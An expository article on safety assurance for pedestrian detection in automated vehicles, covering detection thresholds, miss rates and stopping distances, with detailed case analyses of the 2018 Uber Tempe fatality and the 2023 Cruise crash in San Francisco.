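# Safety assurance for machines that must detect people in order to protect them

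## How a machine detects a person and where the process can fail

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while switched on. To protect a person in the road, it must detect them, predict where they are heading, and brake or steer in time. Engineers call the first step perception. Mobile robots in factories and warehouses also need perception, though they move more slowly and mostly among people familiar with them.

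Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Perception makes this unusually difficult. The detector, which marks where objects are in the sensor data, is nearly always a neural network trained on labelled examples, and even a good one misses some people. Safety depends on which people it misses, for how long, and whether a later step compensates.

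### From sensor to brake

Detection starts with sensor measurements. Cameras record colour and brightness, which helps distinguish a person from a post, but a single image gives distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and measures distance and approach speed well but shape poorly. At this stage, sensors can already miss a person who is behind a parked van or out of range. Even a pedestrian in plain view is a small target that returns few laser points. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports a best lidar score of 56% for pedestrians, compared with 93% for vehicles, on KITTI, a public benchmark recorded in Germany.

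The detector takes the image or point cloud and returns boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Networks tend to propose several overlapping boxes for one person, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its close neighbours. In a crowd, that step can delete the box for a second person half hidden behind the first. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) presents a detector for crowds and reports related failures in the model it was meant to improve. That model merged neighbouring pedestrians into one diffuse blob and responded weakly or not at all to people behind obstacles. Occlusion, when another object hides all or part of a person, has a large effect on detection. The detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones.

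Classification assigns each object a type, such as pedestrian, bicycle or vehicle. Most detectors do this in the same pass that draws the box. A wrong label can leave a person unprotected even when the sensors recorded them clearly, because later steps use the type to predict how the object will move. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) cites the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, where the label changed from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle.

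A tracker then links successive detections of one object into a track, a running record of its position and velocity. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a common lidar-based design in which a Kalman filter forecasts each object's position at the next measurement, then corrects the forecast with the new detection. Other designs run a separate detector on each sensor and merge the results. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes one for racing cars, in which the tracker also corrects for the delay before each detection arrives. A tracker can keep following a person through a short gap in detection. But it may attach a detection to the wrong track or delete a track after too many gaps, and it takes time to confirm a new object. In *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation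 study of roadside sensors that assist cars, a pedestrian had to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake, a rule that guards against false alarms.

The prediction step uses the tracks, their types and usually a map to forecast likely paths for the next few seconds. Even when a person has been detected, a bad forecast may show them waiting at the kerb when they are about to cross. The planner uses the forecasts to choose a path and speed for the car, and it may give too little weight to an object that no forecast places in the lane. Some systems therefore give the planner a second input. In the lidar arrangement above, the laser returns also fill an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of space contain something. This class-agnostic detection registers that space is occupied without deciding what occupies it, so it can catch a person whom the detector missed or mislabelled.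 Finally, the brakes respond to a command after a short delay, and they slow the car less quickly on a wet road.

Newer systems separate these steps less clearly. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo trains the model end to end, but the model still represents objects explicitly, and a separate onboard layer checks the paths. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* discusses a Waymo research model that produces both objects and planned paths directly from camera data, and that Waymo's team found hard to deploy. The design affects assurance because testers can count missed people only if the system outputs the people it detects at some stage.

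### Misses, false alarms and the confidence threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a person who is present and whom the detector does not mark. A false alarm, or false positive, is a mark where there is no person. To count both, researchers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, follow the usual rule that two boxes match if their shared area is more than half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is then

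miss rate = missed people / (detected people + missed people).

Developers must also set the confidence threshold, which is the minimum score a box needs to go on to the tracker. Suppose a street scene contains five people and the detector proposes nine boxes. Five surround the people, with scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.72, 0.41 and 0.12. The other four surround a statue (0.55), a mailbox (0.33), a poster (0.22) and a tree trunk (0.08).

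| Threshold | People detected | People missed | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

Real detectors behave the same way. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 194,909 annotated pedestrians from 31 European cities. Cascade R-CNN missed 10.8% of people at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.2% at a threshold of zero, while ALFNet missed 60.6% and 7.2% at the same thresholds. No car could use a threshold of zero, because it accepts every box the network proposes. A score of 0.75 evidently means something different in each network, so a threshold that suits one detector may not suit another.

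Feifel and colleagues measured how many false alarms a developer must accept to miss as few nearby pedestrians as possible. They trained 44 detectors and tested them on clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 30 km/h under their cautious assumptions. For each detector, they found the highest threshold that gave the fewest misses, then counted "ghost detections", which are false alarms unrelated to any real pedestrian. The best detector produced 0.48 ghost detections per image. At ten images a second, that would be almost five every second before the tracker filters any out. Even at a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors each missed one person out of 348.

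False alarms also do harm, since a car that brakes hard for nothing risks being hit from behind. Some false alarms persist. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracker that kept reporting a nonexistent object for 19 seconds, about 25 metres ahead of a moving car. Developers therefore cannot just set the threshold as low as possible.

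The miss rate also counts every person equally, which weakens it as a measure of safety. In the data Feifel and colleagues used, 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians were in the background and only 348 in the foreground, so the standard benchmark score mostly reflects people whom the car was in no danger of hitting. Volk and colleagues add that scores for single frames don't measure when a person is detected.

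### How long a miss can last

The harm a miss can do depends on how far the car travels before the miss ends. A car needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

to stop, where v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The first term, the reaction distance, grows in proportion to speed. The second, the braking distance, grows with the square of speed, so it is 3.24 times as long at 45 mph as at 25 mph.

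Road engineers use the same formula. TxDOT's *4.11 Sight Distance*, from the Texas road-design manual, assumes a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2 ft/s² (3.4 m/s²). The 2.5 seconds allows for slow drivers, since FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration, gives normal reaction times as about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. A machine can react faster and brake harder. Feifel and colleagues allow 0.4 seconds for processing, and *CarlaNCAP* takes a deceleration of 7.72 m/s² from the protocol of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The lower half of this table applies the formula to those two values.

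| Assumptions | Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road design, human driver | 25 mph | 28.0 m | 18.3 m | 46.3 m |
| Road design, human driver | 45 mph | 50.4 m | 59.3 m | 109.7 m |
| Automated emergency stop | 25 mph | 4.5 m | 8.1 m | 12.6 m |
| Automated emergency stop | 45 mph | 8.0 m | 26.2 m | 34.3 m |

At ten frames a second, a car covers 1.1 metres per frame at 25 mph and 2.0 metres at 45 mph. One missed frame usually does no harm, because a person detected a moment earlier already has a track, and the tracker can predict their position. In a full second, the car covers 11 metres at 25 mph and 20 metres at 45 mph. If a person comes into view exactly at the automated stopping distance and the car detects them one second late, a car travelling at 25 mph hits them before it begins to brake. At 45 mph, it brakes for the last six metres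 and hits them at about 39 mph. Detecting the same person just one frame late at 25 mph means an impact at about 9 mph.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many frames a detector would have to miss to cause a crash in one particular system. A car approached a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h (25 mph), using a lidar detector that ran at ten frames a second and a tracker that dropped a track after nine misses in a row. Physics and simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, at the worst moment was enough to cause a crash. The detector therefore had to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames, nine to lose the track and five more to interrupt the braking for long enough. The same reasoning applies when the obstacle is a person.

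A margin of fourteen misses offers less protection than it may seem to, because misses in consecutive frames are not independent. The frames show almost the same scene, so whatever defeats the detector in one will probably defeat it in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a person in 10% of frames would have a one in ten billion chance of missing that person in ten consecutive frames. Salay and colleagues assume independence in their calculation, but concede that the assumption fails for cars of unusual appearance, where a miss in one frame probably means misses in all the following frames. The same problem arises with people of unusual appearance.

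Intermittent detection can also be dangerous. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash in which Baidu's driving software, Apollo, detected a pedestrian in about 45% of frames during a four-second period. Detection became steady only half a second before the collision, and the car braked too late.

### Failure with nothing broken

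A detector can miss a person even when no part of it has failed. It may miss a man in a dark coat although the camera works, the code runs as written, and the network computes what its training produced. This differs from a fault such as a burst brake line, where a part stops doing what its designers intended. Car makers have long experience with such faults, and the standard ISO 26262 deals with them.

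The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) treats this kind of failure in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It calls the cause a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design is not good enough for the situation, although nothing has broken. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, if it omits how the system should handle an uncommon road sign, or in performance, if a sensor's range is too short. It does no harm until a triggering condition exposes it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's weakness in recognition, and the trigger is the circumstances around that sign. ISO accepts that such weaknesses could be called systematic faults, but holds that they need their own measures. For instance, a spare computer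 protects against a computer that breaks, but if both run the same network on the same image, the spare will also miss any person the first one misses.

As a further safeguard, testers can check ordinary software against a written specification, but nobody can write a complete one for what a person looks like. A rule based on height, upright posture or two visible legs leaves out a wheelchair user, a child in a pushchair and a worker bent over a manhole. According to Salay and colleagues, developers prefer machine learning for perception tasks because these tasks are hard to specify. A human annotator can still say whether a given image contains a person, so testers can check the network's answer on that image. They cannot do this for every image a car will record, and no written rule lets them extend their results to the images they did not test.

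Developers can at least specify a system's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is designed to operate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) defines an ODD for a camera detector, based on a study of where the detector failed. This ODD includes city streets and highways, by day and night, in clear, overcast or snowy weather, but excludes certain combinations, such as a clear night on a city street when the image has a particular low brightness and contrast. These limits are useful only if the vehicle can tell when it has crossed them, and the paper simply assumes a monitor that does this.

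No single test can establish whether a detector is good enough, so developers assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Automotive standards call for one. Developers start with a claim about the whole vehicle and divide it into smaller claims until each rests on something people can measure or inspect. For example, the claim that a robotaxi poses an acceptable risk to pedestrians might rest partly on how often its detector misses them within stopping distance, and partly on how long its tracker can keep following a pedestrian whom the detector temporarily misses. Salay and colleagues want every division to follow by strict deduction, so that uncertain reasoning, such as generalising from test results, happens only at the lowest level. A critic can then object to something specific, such as a test set that contains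 no wheelchair users.

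## The 2018 Tempe crash: detected for 5.6 seconds, never classified as a pedestrian

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was driving at about 44 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. It was dark, but the road was dry and nearly all the street lamps were working. Herzberg was crossing between junctions, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk.

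The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's record of what it detected, how it labelled the object and what path it predicted for it. The agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a timeline based on that record. The automated driving system (ADS) logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the problem was a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design was inadequate for the situation although nothing had broken.

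### What the car recorded

The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. That is roughly three times the 34 metres needed for an automated emergency stop from 45 mph under the assumptions used earlier. She was walking from left to right and the car was in the right-hand lane, so she still had to cross the left-turn lanes and the left through lane before reaching its path.

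| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating (lidar) | Along the left through lane and static, alternating |
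| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

Volk and colleagues cite a sequence of classifications from unknown object, which Uber labeled "other", to vehicle to bicycle. They leave out the radar's initial classification of "vehicle" and the changes back and forth that followed.

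Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that Herzberg would stay outside the car's path, either standing still or moving along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. This would have worked if she had been standing still, as the software predicted, but she was walking to the right. At 1.2 seconds the car could no longer steer around her, and the software recognised an emergency for the first time. The car had begun to slow slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

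The system marked Herzberg as an object for more than five seconds but never labelled her a pedestrian, so testers would count her as a miss only if their scoring required the correct label. Without that requirement, they could have recorded a low miss rate and had no warning of this crash.

### How the prediction rules lost her

Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its goal and its tracking history. The software assigned the goal based on the object's class and position. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the system had already detected the object. The software used both to generate several possible trajectories, which it updated with each new detection.

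When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. It forecast the path as if the object had just appeared, even if the sensors had followed a person halfway across the road. This is why the path returned to "static" at 4.2 seconds and again at 2.6 seconds, although the earlier positions would have shown steady movement.

The software assigned no goal to an object in the "other" class, because it could not predict where an unknown object was heading. It treated the object as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but it meant that the car would not respond to a pedestrian one lane away until she had walked in front of it.

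Trackers commonly change the class they assign to an object. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that classified 47 of 48 road users correctly for most of the time it tracked them. Even so, it assigned one object several classes in turn as its estimate of the object's size grew. The paper proposes using a longer history, so that each object gets the class that is most probable over its whole track. Uber's software could have tolerated an unstable label if it had kept the object's past positions, which did not depend on the label.

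*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) attributes the failed prediction to the path information the software lost each time it reclassified Herzberg. The timeline suggests that this is only part of the explanation. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying her as a bicycle but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A person walks well over a metre in one second, which is enough for lidar to register. The goal the software assigned to a bicycle in a traffic lane evidently outweighed her sideways movement, although the NTSB cautions that the prediction process used more factors than its table lists. Keeping the tracking history might therefore not have been enough unless the software also weighed it differently against the goal.

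Based on a leak, the news site The Information had earlier reported that the system dismissed Herzberg as a "false positive", something to ignore, such as blowing debris. *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* notes that the NTSB's preliminary report didn't mention such a dismissal. The final timeline doesn't either, since the system kept her in its model of the road until impact. But treating her as a static object outside the car's path had much the same effect as dismissing her.

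### Could the car recognise a jaywalker?

News coverage gave a simpler account, in which the car could not recognise someone who was jaywalking. The wording came from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, released two weeks before the agency's board met to decide the cause. Fortune (2019) quoted its key line, that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Daily Sabah's *Uber's self-driving software wasn't aware of jaywalkers* (2019) said the car had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was jaywalking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* said the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019) was more careful, saying the car could not anticipate what jaywalkers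 would do.

The NTSB is partly responsible for the stronger version. In both documents it wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Read alone, that sentence implies that a rule stopped the classifier from labeling people as pedestrians away from crosswalks. Elsewhere the NTSB describes a rule in the prediction step. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it might still predict a path across the road from their observed velocity, provided that it continually detected them and classified them as pedestrians. This rule would make no sense if the system could not classify them as pedestrians. The NTSB's analysis also states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying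 objects.

The NTSB's more detailed passages therefore support the Fox Business wording. They also show that the jaywalking rule did not directly produce any of the forecasts in the timeline, because the software applied it only to pedestrians and never classified Herzberg as one. The rule would have mattered if the software had reclassified her as a pedestrian late, for example at 2.6 seconds. The system would then have had neither a goal nor a history for her, and would have needed further consistent detections before it could predict that she was crossing.

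These readings call for different remedies. If a rule had stopped the classifier from using the pedestrian label away from crosswalks, deleting the rule would have solved the problem. A classifier that keeps changing its label for a person pushing a bicycle may also fail with someone pushing a pram or a loaded cart, and only testing with such people would reveal it. Neither NTSB document explains what about Herzberg's appearance caused the misclassification. The stronger version persists in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes the alleged flaw as a failure to recognise "the jaywalking pedestrian".

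Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. The central median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company trained operators for such encounters with motorised dummies on a closed course, but it left jaywalking out of the software's list of pedestrian goals.

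### A second without braking

Even after the software detected the emergency, it did not brake hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit on it makes the braking build up gradually.

In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

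Together, these rules almost ruled out hard braking for a person who stayed in the car's path. Action suppression began only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision. A second later the car was nearly 20 metres closer, so braking within the limits was even less able to prevent the collision, and the rule against braking only to reduce severity applied. The software could brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, for instance because the person had moved.

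Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger. It handled the trade-off between misses and false alarms by leaving real emergencies to the operator, but the software did not alert the operator when suppression began. According to the NTSB's timeline, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, after suppression had ended, although IEEE Spectrum reported that the two were simultaneous.

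Early reports described the restriction more broadly. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, repeats Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. It also says the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact, rather than 1.2. The final account specifies that the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only when that would prevent the crash.

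The limits also determined how early the car had to start braking. Suppose that it is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and must stop before reaching the pedestrian. At 5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². During that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels

20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 = 25.7 m.

The car is then moving at 15.1 m/s and braking at the full 7 m/s², so it needs another 15.1²/(2 × 7) = 16.3 metres. The total is 42 metres, which a car at 20 m/s covers in about 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin that long before impact. At that moment the software had classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and it did not recognise the emergency for another 0.9 seconds.

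The same calculation shows how much each limit mattered. In the last column of this table, there is no suppression and the car starts braking 1.2 seconds, or 24 metres, from the pedestrian. The bottom row uses the average deceleration that Tempe police determined the car could achieve on that road, 0.92 g or about 9 m/s².

| Braking limits | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Latest start before impact | Impact speed if braking starts at 1.2 s |
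|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | 42 m | 2.1 s | 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk 20 m/s³ | 32 m | 1.6 s | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s², no jerk limit | 29 m | 1.4 s | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s², no jerk limit | 22 m | 1.1 s | Stops just short |

The bottom two rows are idealised, since real brakes take a moment to reach full force, but they still show that removing only the one-second wait would have achieved little. With the original jerk limit, a car that braked at once would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. The car also did not need to stop completely, because slowing down would have given her more time to walk clear.

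### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

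After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds after City Safety would have begun braking, but it then delayed its response by a second.

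These results depend on favourable assumptions. Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors, which detected the pedestrian as soon as she was within radar range and the camera's field of view, 50 metres ahead. It also assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber's system failed because it could not correctly interpret what its sensors detected, and Volvo's simulation did not allow for a similar failure in City Safety. Herzberg is visible in recordings from the forward camera of Uber's ADS only from about two seconds before impact, later than the simulated warning, although City Safety used a different camera and also had radar. Avoiding the crash in 17 of the 20 variations does not mean that City Safety had an 85% chance of avoiding it, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of movements, and the NTSB does not report how likely each one was.

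The simulated performance also exceeds the capabilities that the NTSB lists for City Safety. The agency says the system worked for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. In the simulation, the car was travelling at slightly more than 43 mph when braking began and slowed to below 10 mph, a reduction of at least 33 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

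Physical tests give the conclusion some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same Volvo model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In earlier Euro NCAP tests, a related Volvo with the same generation of technology had avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded only that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but it was more definite that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all its capabilities.

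### The operator and the probable cause

With City Safety off and its own emergency braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed low in the centre console. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

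An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Four days later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly towards the site could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres). On the night of the crash, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

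The agency also blamed her working conditions. People are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and they watch less closely as it becomes more reliable, which is known as automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, yet Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. A safety case that relied on an attentive operator would have had to address this evidence, but Uber had no formal safety plan.

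The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing causes were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. It cited as further factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not adequately oversee the testing. The agency made recommendations to regulators to address the inadequate oversight.

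Marc Green, writing on the website Visual Expert, objects to this ranking. He argues that the NTSB correctly described how dozens of uneventful trips wear down a driver's vigilance, then inexplicably named the driver as the cause. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, gave more weight to the company's role, and ISHN quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions at Uber. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Ryan et al. add that the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* reports that criminal liability fell on the operator.

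For safety assurance, Green's objection is persuasive. The operator's inattention explains why no one intervened, but not why the car needed someone to intervene. The NTSB itself found that a system under development will have limitations, and that the danger they pose depends on the other safeguards. Uber had weakened several of those safeguards at once, and the remaining one was an operator doing a task that people are known to do badly.

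### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules that contributed to the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. City Safety stayed on while the ADS was driving, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several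 seconds.

Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but the evidence came from slow driving on a short loop. A car at 25 mph needs much less room to stop than one at 45 mph, so its system has more time to confirm that a hazard is real. The false alarms that had worried Uber might still have been a problem at the higher speed.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than four seconds before that impact, nearly twice as early as the old limits required. But Uber wrote this software after the crash, and success on a case the engineers already knew is weak evidence of how the system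 would handle the next unusual pedestrian. The rerun also did not test the most important repair to the prediction rules, the retained history. The new classifier labelled Herzberg correctly early on, so the result does not show whether that history would have protected her if the label had kept changing.

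## The 2023 San Francisco crash: a tracked pedestrian lost and then dragged

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty driverless taxi. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company largely owned by General Motors.

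Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, Cruise's software labelled the woman as a pedestrian. It did so 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, tracked her as she walked across the taxi's lane, and lost track of her only after the Nissan hit her.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of the crash. Exponent's analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), merges the timelines scattered through both documents. Cruise paid for both documents and blacked out much of Exponent's text. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent's findings against Cruise are therefore more dependable than those in Cruise's favour.

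| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Slowing for a red light | Lidar detects the woman; software starts a pedestrian track |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk ahead |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane for the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | About 17.6 | Software drops her track |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
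| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
| −0.3 | About 19 | Software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi's front bumper hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

### How the software lost her

The woman had started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal, after the light for both cars turned green. She walked across the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. By 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its software's forecasts for her and the Nissan pointed to a possible collision. But Exponent found that the software checked those forecasts only for conflicts with the taxi's own path, not for collisions between other road users, so it did not forecast her return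 to the taxi's lane.

The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds, and the software dropped her track within the first second. After that, it recognised her only intermittently. A person tumbling over a car neither looks nor moves like a pedestrian, which probably explains why the detector kept losing her and the tracker could not link the remaining detections.

The taxi braked only because its software used a form of class-agnostic detection, which registered that the space ahead was occupied. The software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so it could brake for the pedestrian without classifying her as one. Koopman lists this among the things that went right. But the software reacted only once she was in the lane, whereas a continuous track could have shown her approaching. Braking reduced the taxi's speed by just 0.5 mph before impact.

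### Could the taxi have stopped?

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if its software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, which was just when she landed in the lane. This figure allows for the delay in the brakes but leaves no time for the software to detect her and respond. With the values used earlier for an automated emergency stop, 0.4 seconds of processing and a deceleration of 7.72 m/s², a car at 18.4 mph (8.23 m/s) needs

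8.23 × 0.4 + 8.23²/(2 × 7.72) = 7.7 m

to stop, and the taxi had 6.55 metres. It would have hit her at about 9 mph, half the actual speed. A system that was still tracking her and began to respond as she separated from the Nissan, 0.39 seconds before she landed, would have stopped short of her.

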